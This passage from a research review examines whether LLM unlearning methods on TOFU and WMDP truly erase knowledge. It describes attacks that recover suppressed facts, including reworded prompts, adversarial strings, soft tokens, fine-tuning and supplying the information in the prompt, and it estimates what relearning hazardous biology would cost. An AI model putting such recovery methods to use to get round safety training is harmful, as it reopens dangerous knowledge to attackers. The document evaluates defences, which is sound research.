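Li and colleagues took questions from TOFU, but their forget set consisted of 40 real-world facts instead of facts about invented authors. The models had learned these facts in their main training, and Maini and colleagues use facts of this kind to check that general knowledge survives. Li and colleagues measured success by word overlap, the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B began with an overlap of 0.82. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, reduced it to 0.08 on the forgotten facts and kept 0.69 on the others.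 The best of the older unlearning methods, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, gave overlaps of 0.30 on the forgotten facts and 0.62 on the others. ROME left the model with almost no correct answers, although it did nearly as well as AlphaEdit in a further test where they merged five questions into each edit.

The ranking of methods changed when the models had to forget invented business contracts learned through fine-tuning. AlphaEdit again reduced the overlap on forgotten facts, to 0.05, but it also reduced the overlap on the other facts to 0.25. Training the model to refuse did better, with 0.18 on the forgotten facts and 0.86 on the others. The editing methods also differed in how well they coped with reworded questions. On the real-world facts, rewording raised the overlap only from 0.08 to 0.14 for AlphaEdit, but from 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE, another editing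 method.

These results are reasonable if the goal is suppression, but they can't establish erasure. Li and colleagues defend refusal as the right target because a model should answer "I don't know" when asked about something that wasn't in its training data. Many chatbots are supposed to do this, but the TOFU reference model often doesn't. It has learned to answer questions about authors confidently, and it makes up answers about those missing from its training data. A model that refuses may therefore be easy to distinguish from the reference model.

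Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used TOFU's invented authors and its forget quality measure. They tested three editing methods on Llama-2-7B with 20 authors to forget, using three kinds of new answer for each method: the word "dummy", a wrong answer, or a polite evasion. Two of the nine combinations passed the 0.05 threshold, while none of the ordinary unlearning methods did.

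ROME passed with "dummy", scoring 0.121, but it badly damaged the model, whose utility was 0.153, compared with 0.614 for the reference. The other method to pass, IKE, scored 0.249 with wrong answers and kept a utility of 0.473, but it doesn't change the weights. It places examples of the desired answers in front of each question, so anyone who runs the model without those examples gets the original, with all the influence of the authors it was supposed to forget. Hossain and Kagal acknowledge that this limits IKE where users can reach the knowledge still in the model.

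IKE probably scored well because its edits used wrong answers from TOFU's own list, which also supplies the wrong answers in the truth ratio. In the Montenegro example, the right answer scored 0.6 and the five wrong ones 0.3 each. If an edit raises one wrong answer to 0.9, the average of the five rises to 0.42 and the truth ratio from 0.5 to 0.7. The model then appears to know less about her, although the right answer is exactly as likely as before. With these answers, IKE's average truth ratio was 0.712, close to the reference's 0.674. With "dummy" as the new answer, it was only 0.508, and IKE failed the test.

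A replacement can thus bring a model's answers closer to those of the reference without removing anything. Similarly, a developer could respond to the employee's erasure request by teaching the model a false phone number for her.

### Six methods and an attack

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, examined whether supposedly erased information could still be extracted from models with a high forget quality. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, on data about all the TOFU authors and then applied six unlearning methods to it.

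Four of the methods change the model's weights. NPO and SimNPO train the model away from the answers it should forget, and AltPO also trains it towards plausible alternatives. RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of the material to be forgotten. The other two methods change only the prompt. SPUL adds a few trained vectors to it, and ICUL adds examples that include a wrong answer.

The table gives forget quality for each size of forget set, and the attack success rate for the methods that Gupta and colleagues attacked.

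| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Attack success rate (2 authors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not attacked |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not attacked |

NPO, SimNPO and AltPO stayed above 0.91 throughout. None of the methods in the original TOFU paper came close to that without severely damaging the model. Model utility was also steady, at about 0.48 to 0.53 for the four methods that change the weights.

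The differences in the first column are smaller than they look, because with 40 questions the score can only move in steps. A forget quality of 0.919 corresponds to a gap of five questions and 0.765 to a gap of six, so one question separates RMU from NPO. Maini and colleagues got the same score as RMU's, to within rounding, when they compared two reference models that had not been trained on the authors to be forgotten.

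The p-values don't support Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the two prompt-based methods get much worse as the number of authors grows. SPUL's scores imply a gap of 0.225 with 40 questions, about 0.17 with 200 and about 0.14 with 400. The score fell sharply even though the measured gap shrank, because the test became more sensitive. Small samples tend to exaggerate gaps, so SPUL may not have improved either. A method with the same flaw at every size would produce this pattern.

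Gupta and colleagues tested the attacks only on the four methods that change the weights, using the 40 questions about two authors. A second language model, which had not been fine-tuned on TOFU, reworded or reframed each question in eight broad ways and revised prompts that failed. Another model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. The attack success rate is the share of responses that scored above 0.2.

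The rates ranged from 72.8% for NPO to 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the model without any unlearning. By this measure, the best of the four methods stopped fewer than one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The rates also varied widely with the kind of prompt, from 45% to 95% for individual combinations.

Such rates are hard to compare across studies. The attack followed the approach of *REBEL* (2026). *REBEL* reported rates of 36.25% for NPO and 60% for SimNPO with 20 authors to forget, although the two methods looked broadly similar on the usual measures. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the rates for the two methods differed by less than two percentage points.

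### Other languages and a human check

The team also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without any of the tricks. Only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) counted as leaks. German had the highest leak rate, at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks.

This does not show that the knowledge is safe in other languages. Gupta and colleagues say the figure is not directly comparable with the attack success rate, because the prompts and the measure of leakage differ. For the translations, they measured leakage by word overlap, which can miss a correct answer written in another script when the reference answer is in English. The models had also learned about the fictional authors in English, so even the model with no unlearning might answer poorly in Japanese. That model's results in the seven languages would have helped to settle this.

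To check the automated judge, a team member assessed ten responses without knowing which method had produced them or how the judge had classified them. The two assessments matched on seven responses. The judge wrongly classified two of the other three as leaks. One said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they are a florist and a game developer, but the judge scored it 0.739, well above the threshold for a leak. The other gave the wrong genre for a different author. The third response did reveal the correct information, but the judge scored it 0.190 and didn't count it as a leak.

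Ten examples, chosen to cover a range of cases, are too few to estimate how often the judge is wrong. Across all 1,280 attack responses, its scores closely followed word overlap with the correct answers (correlation 0.924). This is limited evidence that the judge is accurate, because a wrong answer in the right format can also share many words with the correct one. For example, "His father was an architect and his mother was a journalist" differs from the correct answer in only two places.

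### The missing control

Gupta and colleagues attacked the model that had not undergone unlearning, but they did not attack the retrained reference. They needed a reference to calculate forget quality, so they could have attacked it too. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 72.8% reflects a failure to erase.

If attacks succeeded 70% of the time on the reference model, which never saw the two authors, NPO would be within three percentage points of perfect erasure by this measure. If they succeeded 10% of the time, most of the successful attacks on NPO would point to knowledge left over from training. The 87.5% rate for the model with no unlearning doesn't show which case holds, because it measures only how much the attacks recover when all the knowledge is present.

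The reference could plausibly have a rate well above zero. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a considerable share of the answers from a TOFU model trained without the forget set still contain the target information, including some that seem hard to guess. The paper suggests that the retained authors are similar enough to the forgotten ones for the model to infer some of the answers.

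Some answers in the attack study are also easy to guess. Gupta and colleagues give the example of SimNPO, which had a forget quality of 0.999 but still revealed that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose surname means "the Kuwaiti", was born in Kuwait City. Another response that counted as a leak correctly identified him as male. The attack also revised prompts after a failure, which gives a model several chances to guess.

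Other responses can't be explained this way. One model's response was that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. Another model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence from the training data about how Nikolai Abilov's parents' professions had influenced him. A model never trained on these authors would be very unlikely to produce that sentence. These cases are good evidence that some influence remained, but they don't show how common it was.

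Including the control would not be difficult. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tests whether an outsider can tell from a model's answers which questions belong to the forget set, and runs the same test on the retrained reference. The test did no better than chance on the reference, as it should, which makes any success against a changed model easier to interpret.

The attack results do provide evidence about suppression. If a developer has promised that users can't get certain information out of a model, it matters little whether the reference would reveal it too. A Microsoft Research blog post about the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. The experiment supports that description, but can't determine whether the information was forgotten or just hidden.

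### Two questions in one prompt

Forgotten information can sometimes be recovered without an attack. Thaker and colleagues assumed an ordinary user who asks ordinary questions. They changed the TOFU test only slightly, by putting two questions in one prompt, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should remember.

The retrained reference handled this well. It made up an answer about Abilov, who was not in its training data, and correctly named the retained author, Adwoa Ampomah. A model trained to say "I don't know" refused to answer either question. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to recognise questions about forgotten authors, but the classifier labelled the whole prompt harmless, and the model named both authors correctly. Both methods had performed well when the questions were asked separately. Pairing the questions hardly affected gradient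 ascent, which has a weaker overall record.

Thaker and colleagues gave the reference the same kind of prompt, so their example avoids the problem with the attack study. The reference distinguished between the two authors and the changed models did not, so they failed to match it. This failure doesn't necessarily mean that they retained the knowledge. The model that refused both questions revealed nothing about Abilov, but it withheld an answer about Ampomah that it should have given.

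Thaker and colleagues also built a filter that replaces the model's answer with an apology whenever a forgotten author's name appears in the question or the answer. It blocked every question about the forgotten authors in the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% in the largest, where it missed one question that used only a surname. It never blocked a question about a retained author. The filter works because nearly every TOFU question and answer contains the author's full name. A filter for the employee's name would miss a question about "the woman who ran customer support in 2019".

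### When the test supplies the answer

Tests that try to recover forgotten knowledge can also mislead by putting that knowledge into the model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) first examines relearning tests that use only material from the retain set.

Feng and colleagues tried this on Phi-1.5, which could not have learned the TOFU biographies because its developer released it before TOFU existed. They turned the biographies into 2,000 multiple-choice questions. After they trained the model on questions about some of the authors, it also became significantly better at questions about authors left out of that training. It must have learned patterns that the invented authors share, or how the wrong options differ from the right ones. A tester who saw the same improvement in a changed model could easily mistake it for recovered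 knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues guarded against this by giving their retrained reference model the same further training.

A prompt can also carry information. Some attacks use a computer search to find a string of text that makes a model answer forbidden questions. Feng and colleagues examined a published attack in which a 100-token string raised a model's accuracy to nearly 55% on a multiple-choice test of about 1,300 biology questions. Each token came from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the string could hold about 1,500 bits. Writing down the correct option for 55% of the questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle have contained the answers.

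This calculation alone is not very persuasive, because the attackers had fitted the string to fewer than ten questions and could hardly have encoded hundreds of other answers in it. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small model on the test questions until it had memorised them, and searched for a string that worked on this model. They then gave the string to the original model, which had not been trained on the questions and so had no forgotten knowledge to recover. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

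The format of the questions also affects the results. The published attack achieved 53.9% when the model only had to choose a letter, but 26.3% when it had to write out its answer. Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information an attack can bring in and testing models in the formats people will use.

*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even clearer case. A soft token is a list of numbers that an attacker feeds directly into the model in place of a word. The attacker, who needs access to the model's weights, adjusts these numbers until the model produces a chosen text. Extracting a TOFU answer from Llama-2 took an average of 2.95 soft tokens when the model had been trained on all the fictional authors, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after it had been treated with one of seven unlearning methods.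 It took 3.07 when the model had never been trained on TOFU.

Chen and colleagues support this with statistical tests that found no significant difference between the models. That is weak evidence that the models are the same, because the numbers varied widely from one answer to the next. A high forget quality is unreliable because it rests on the same inference. In their other experiment, which doesn't depend on this inference, they made the models produce strings of random characters that could not have been in any training data. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. An attack that can extract any text from any model doesn't show what a particular model remembers.

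These objections apply less to the attacks by Gupta and colleagues. Their prompts were in ordinary language, and the model that wrote them had not been fine-tuned on the TOFU authors, so it could hardly have included the name of a literary prize. The more serious doubt about their rates is that a model may have guessed some answers. They could measure how often this happens by giving the same prompts to the retrained reference.

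## The WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge

Building a model that never learned about TOFU's invented authors takes little compute, so a tester can use one for comparison. A developer whose model can help someone make a pathogen has no such comparison model, because the developer's model learned biology from many texts in its main training. Researchers who try to remove dangerous capabilities often measure progress with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024).

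### Questions that stand in for danger

AI developers already tested their models for dangerous capabilities in 2024, but they kept the tests private, and each test covered only a few scenarios. Li and colleagues wanted a test that anyone could use. Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would help attackers, so the team wrote questions about closely related knowledge instead. Some questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge. For example, research on making existing viruses more transmissible comes before designing new ones, so a model that has lost knowledge of the first should also have lost much of its knowledge of the second. Other questions cover neighbouring topics or single components of an attack.

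Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than 200,000 US dollars. They began with a threat model for each field. The cybersecurity model divides an attack into four stages, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. About two thirds of the cybersecurity questions concern finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, which Li and colleagues consider the hardest stage in many attacks. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed any that an expert judged too sensitive.

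The paper describes 4,157 questions, but the version researchers used in 2026 has 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

The questions leave out the most dangerous knowledge, because publishing it would be dangerous. They also mostly leave out defensive knowledge such as laboratory safety, because a model should keep it. Each question tests one piece of knowledge, whereas an attacker has to combine many. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may be unable to work out the whole sequence of steps, so a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. They are more confident about low scores, and think that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. Most of the later dispute is about this inference from low scores.

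The WMDP team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and used them as a private test of whether the published questions are a fair stand-in for more dangerous ones. Two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after treatment to remove the hazardous knowledge. This is decent evidence that the treatment affects more than the published questions. But both sets had the same format and scoring, so any weakness in the format affects both. Neither set measures what a person could achieve with the model's help, which is the standard for capability removal.

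### The method published with the benchmark

The same paper introduced a removal method called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). Most later work uses the name RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats CUT and RMU as the same method.

CUT works on activations, the lists of numbers that a model's layers compute as it reads a text. Li and colleagues assume that these numbers reflect what the model knows about the text, and fine-tune the model so that its activations on hazardous text resemble a novice's. To find the direction of the change, they give the original model two short prompts about a topic X, such as penetration testing (breaking into a computer system to test its security):

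h = M₀("You are a novice at X") − M₀("You are an expert at X")

Here M₀ stands for the original model's activations at one chosen layer. The difference, h, points from expert to novice. Training then minimises the sum of two terms:

forget loss = average of ‖M(x) − (M₀(x) + c·h)‖² over hazardous texts x

retain loss = average of ‖M(y) − M₀(y)‖² over harmless texts y

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

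M stands for the activations of the model being trained. The forget loss reaches zero when every hazardous text produces its original activations shifted by c·h, where c sets the size of the shift. The retain loss reaches zero when harmless texts produce the same activations as before. Raising α protects general ability but weakens the effect on the hazardous text.

Neither term uses a question or an answer, and CUT never trains on WMDP. For the hazardous text, Li and colleagues collected biology papers and passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The harmless text came from Wikipedia. The forget set in an erasure request is a definite collection of records, but here it is only a sample, from which the method has to generalise to a whole field of knowledge.

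Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, describe RMU in the same two parts: it perturbs the activations in some layers when the prompt is harmful and preserves them when it is not. But a model treated this way doesn't behave much like a human novice, who can still respond coherently to a question about viruses. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, which examined the internals of such a model, RMU mostly works by adding a large amount of "junk" to the model's internal signal in hazardous contexts, which makes the model incoherent.

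The table shows the percentage accuracies that Li and colleagues reported for CUT in 2024. MMLU is a general knowledge test with roughly 14,000 questions on 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

At the time this was a large improvement. Three older methods all left Zephyr-7B's biology score at 45% or higher and reduced its general knowledge more than CUT did. Li and colleagues didn't try to remove the chemistry knowledge, because they doubted that the gain in safety would justify the damage to the model.

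Both models are now small and old, but the scoring method is still in use. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both still use Zephyr-7B and measure success by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU.

### Why 25% is weak evidence

The tester takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer to a question. A model that knows nothing about the subject will get about a quarter of the questions right. A model that knows every answer but always picks A will get the same score if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. A model that becomes incoherent whenever it reads about hacking may also score near 25%, even if its weights still contain the knowledge.

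If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. Zephyr-7B's biology score of 65.5% corresponds to knowing 54% of the answers, and its score after CUT to knowing about 6%. This drop may overstate how much knowledge the model lost, because k counts only the knowledge that it can turn into the right letter when tested this way.

Li and colleagues ran two further tests to address this problem. In the first, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the right answer from the model's activations. The probe did only slightly better than chance at every layer, so they concluded that CUT does more than mask the knowledge. Deeb and Roger reply that a probe can miss information that is in the weights. This objection is strong for CUT, which trains the model to have unusual activations on this kind of text. A probe could fail on those activations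 even if the knowledge survives elsewhere.

The second test was an automated search for text that would make Yi-34B answer a prompt. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the treated model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. The test used only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. Deeb and Roger cite later work, also led by Nathaniel Li, in which people got past RMU with hand-written conversations, although RMU had held up well against many automated attacks.

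Li and colleagues stated in 2024 that their method, CUT, doesn't prevent relearning in open-weight models. In January 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reported that current unlearning methods still fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

### Giving back some facts and testing others

Retraining the treated model on the WMDP questions and then asking them again is the obvious relearning test, but the model may learn the answers from the retraining itself, as it may in some of the TOFU tests. A tester could use fewer questions or fewer training steps and measure how quickly the score recovers, but someone would still have to decide what speed counts as too fast. Deeb and Roger's experiment avoids this difficulty.

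They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. A method has removed the answer if the model's final weights would be no different, apart from the usual randomness of training, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the model's weights before treatment, U is the removal method, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can check this directly, because it would mean retraining the model in a world where the organisation started a year later. The experiment estimates it as follows:

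1. Choose facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century.
2. Apply the removal method to all of them.
3. Divide the facts at random into five parts, and train the treated model on four of them. Deeb and Roger call these four parts T.
4. Test the model only on the fifth part, V.

The model cannot infer V from anything in T, so if it can answer the questions in V after training on T, the answers must already have been in its weights. Training on T seems to undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, which the removal method had created for both T and V. To distinguish recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge, a test must ask different questions from those used in training, about facts that are independent of the training facts.

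WMDP didn't meet that condition as published, because several questions draw on the same information and others test skills, so Deeb and Roger filtered it. They also used general knowledge questions from MMLU, grouped into categories with little in common, and a set of random birthdays for invented people. To check the design, they took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on T. Its accuracy on V reached 31.2% at best, not far above guessing.

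The original model also has to go through the same training, since practice with the question format could raise any model's score. The recovery rate compares the two:

recovery rate = treated model's accuracy on V after training on T / original model's accuracy on V after training on T

Deeb and Roger tested three methods: RMU, a version of gradient ascent that also trains on a retain set, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and set each method's strength so that general accuracy fell by no more than 5%. With every method, accuracy on facts the model had learned in its main training returned to at least 88% of the original level.

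That percentage is not adjusted for guessing. If the original model scored 60% on V, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, while a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 42%. Counting only the scores above 25%, the treated model would have recovered 79% of the original's knowledge. Each score also has a margin of error of up to about 5.5 percentage points, because V had only 157 questions and the team ran each test twice. Neither guessing nor the margin of error changes the conclusion that most of the knowledge had survived.

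Applying RMU too weakly doesn't explain the result either. Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that the model lost its general knowledge, with accuracy on the retain set dropping to 25%, but it could still recover the years of historical events that RMU was supposed to remove.

The results differed for the birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the model by fine-tuning before they could remove them. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, this is close to the rate expected from guessing. Facts from a recent fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from the main training, and Deeb and Roger warn that tests which rely on fine-tuned facts may exaggerate how robust a method is. TOFU is such a test, but Deeb and Roger had only one dataset of this kind, so their result is a reason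 to be careful with TOFU results more than a measure of how much to correct them.

A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might not bring back V even though V was still there. Deeb and Roger built a model that was meant to hide particular people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Training on T raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. The test therefore worked in this artificial case, but it could miss facts hidden in other ways.

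The experiment is also about facts, whereas the pathogen request concerns a capability. Deeb and Roger say it would be hard to divide an ability such as coding into independent parts. A companion post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, argues that skills depend on information too. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, which a developer could in principle remove like any other fact. That may be right, but measurement would still be a problem, because teaching a model half of Python's syntax would probably help it work out some of the rest.

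### Scoring 23 models in two ways

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published on 23 November 2026, studied models that other teams had released after applying removal methods to WMDP's cybersecurity material. It found that most of the methods it tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". "Hide" here describes an effect of the training, not deliberate concealment by the models.

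A Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes two ways of scoring 23 models. In the usual method, the model picks a letter, and some models scored near 25%. The second method drops the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before the treatment.

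This comparison involves no further training, so the test can't have given the models new knowledge. It usefully complements Deeb and Roger's experiment and takes much less computation. But it has a different source of error, because the wording of a right answer can hint that it is right. A model trained on no text about cybersecurity would probably rank the right answer first somewhat more than a quarter of the time, and its score would be the proper baseline.

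Lucky guesses work in the other direction. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses, Zephyr-7B's original score of 42.9% in cybersecurity consists of about 24% known and 19% guessed correctly. Nearly half of its right answers would then be lucky guesses, and nobody should expect it to repeat all of those in another format. A model could keep all its knowledge and still repeat well under 100% of its right answers, so "most" is a fairly demanding standard. The other nine models' failure to rank the right answer first doesn't show that they have lost the knowledge.

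Shone and Dunlap also looked at individual neurons, the units inside feed-forward layers, to find out how the methods lower the score. They liken the mechanism behind the best-generalising methods to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. Here the trigger is text about cybersecurity, which disrupts the model's processing. 凤凰网 reports that the methods with the best results on the letter test belong to this group. With others, including gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the model seems to nearly reach the right answer before its last layers suppress it. NPO and SimNPO were among the methods with a forget quality above 0.91 on TOFU. In some models, the researchers restored suppressed answers to first place, which is more direct evidence that the weights still held them.

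*Erase or Hide?* reaches a similar conclusion about widely used methods, finding that they create neurons that hide the target knowledge, which can then resurface in later training. The paper proposes a method that discourages such neurons and reports that it reliably erases the knowledge. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, also say that they can remove WMDP facts robustly, by leaving alone the general representations that those facts share with everything else. The evidence against current methods therefore doesn't show that removal after training is impossible. But CUT also looked robust in its own paper, and people who didn't design a method are better placed to find its weaknesses.

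### Harm to legitimate knowledge

Here, MMLU measures how much general ability a model keeps after unlearning, as model utility does in TOFU. Zephyr-7B lost only 1.5 points on MMLU after unlearning with CUT. Its scores in college biology and college computer science held up, but Li and colleagues found that its scores in virology and computer security fell sharply. They write that CUT removes even introductory knowledge of these two subjects.

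The overall score barely reflects this because it averages over 57 subjects. If every subject counted equally, a fall of 30 points in two of them would lower the average by about one point. Someone who reads only the average would think that the treatment had done almost no harm, even though the model might now give nonsense to a nursing student who asks how a flu vaccine works.

The damage occurred because CUT's retain text came from general Wikipedia articles, so little in the training helped the model keep its elementary virology. Li and colleagues had collected harmless texts on biology and computing for this purpose, but CUT worked better without them. They suspected that text too similar to the hazardous material would reteach the model what it was supposed to forget. A developer who uses CUT therefore has to choose between preserving harmless knowledge of a subject and thoroughly removing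 the dangerous knowledge.

The boundary may not exist inside the model. 凤凰网 describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates both for questions about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel, making the model more likely to output "John" in each case. Disabling this neuron to reduce the model's hacking ability could also make it worse at answering questions about the Bible.

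Removing hazardous knowledge is especially awkward in cybersecurity, because the people who defend a network need to know how attackers get in. Li and colleagues accept that removal may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest that a developer offer the treated model to the public and keep an untreated one for approved users, such as security professionals and virologists. The developer would then have to verify who its customers are and what they intend to do.

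### Suppression in a hosted model

That arrangement only works if the developer keeps control of the weights, and Li and colleagues designed their method mainly for this situation. A student with an account on the service can't retrain the model on virology questions, so the student can't recover knowledge that comes back only after retraining.

Suppression also adds a second, different kind of barrier behind ordinary refusal. A model tricked out of refusing gives the best answer it can, but if the developer has also applied a method like RMU, that answer may be gibberish, and the user then has to defeat the suppression too. Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that a tricked model would lack the knowledge altogether. The later experiments don't support that, but the barrier can still help a hosted service, particularly one that also screens requests and closes the accounts of people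 who keep trying.

Deeb and Roger partly agree. They concede that safety doesn't strictly require removing information, and that making it hard enough to reach could be sufficient. But they worry that nobody knows how to measure "hard enough". Testers can't try every possible prompt, and estimates of how well a model resists manipulation have tended to be too optimistic. RMU, for example, resisted automated attacks, but people then got past it.

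So the case for suppression in a hosted model is sound, but a WMDP score can't show that a particular model's suppression will withstand attack. To test that, the developer would need skilled people to attack the service with the same access as a customer, for as long as a determined customer might. If customers can fine-tune the model through the service, the testers need to do that too. Li and colleagues propose that the developer reapply the removal method after each customer's fine-tuning, before the customer can use the resulting model.

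The protection lasts only while the weights stay private. If the developer publishes them or someone steals them, an attacker can do everything Deeb and Roger did. A developer who plans to release a model openly therefore has reason to intervene before or during training, by filtering dangerous material out of the data or by confining it to a part of the model that can be deleted later, as Anthropic has done in experiments.

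## Models trained without dangerous material

If a developer keeps dangerous text out of the training data, the model never learns from it and nobody has to remove the knowledge later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models this way and then tried to teach them the missing biology. This took far longer than it did with models that were given safeguards only after training. An attacker with enough data and computing power can still put the knowledge back, so success depends on how much of each the attacker needs.

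### Sorting the training text

Checking every document with a large model would cost too much, so O'Brien and colleagues sorted the text in two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents that the WMDP team had collected as examples of hazardous biology. A simple program searched the training text for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into training.
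2. A much smaller language model, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, classified the rest. It would keep a page that advises people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens, for example, but reject one on how to create a pathogen.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing used for training. O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The baseline model was trained on unfiltered text. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document the blocklist had caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. For the "weak filter" model, they also used the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the excluded share there to 4.96%.

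Much of the excluded text was harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Even so, the filtered models did as well as the baseline on tests of general ability. They scored around chance on WMDP's biology questions when the test compared the probabilities of full answers instead of answer letters.

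O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is applied after training and, much like RMU, scrambles a model's activations when it processes a hazardous topic. Circuit breaking lowered the score on the multiple-choice version of WMDP further than filtering did, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen circuit breaking.

### Teaching the missing biology

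The ranking changed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP team's biology documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Other researchers had consistently undone earlier defences within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout the test, and lasted more than ten times as long as the circuit-breaking models.

Circuit breaking soon stopped working during fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. Similarly, in Siddiqui and colleagues' test on unusual aeroplanes, further training on the retain set revealed what a network had kept.

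O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens isn't very much. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so an attack of that size needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed could do that in about nine hours. This would cost about 45 US dollars at 5 dollars an hour, compared with about 80,000 dollars for the original training. An attacker who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands more.

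*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar cost for models that process protein sequences instead of text. Fine-tuning on the filtered-out viral proteins restored performance almost entirely and cost about 50 dollars for a single run. Larger models needed more computing.

An attacker may have to spend far more on good data than on chips. O'Brien and colleagues point to how much the WMDP team spent on datasets and questions that are fairly harmless by design. Collecting dangerous material may take rarer expertise. These obstacles would stop a student more reliably than a funded group that employs biologists, but nobody has measured how data quality affects the attack.

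### When the answer is in the prompt

An attacker may not need to change a filtered model's weights if the missing information can be put in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, because they had learned to read and reason well enough from the rest of their training.

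This matters for models that can search the web, because the training text came largely from the web and a search tool may find much of what the filter removed. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts, because circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes the topic, wherever the information comes from. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

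### Resistance as a cost curve

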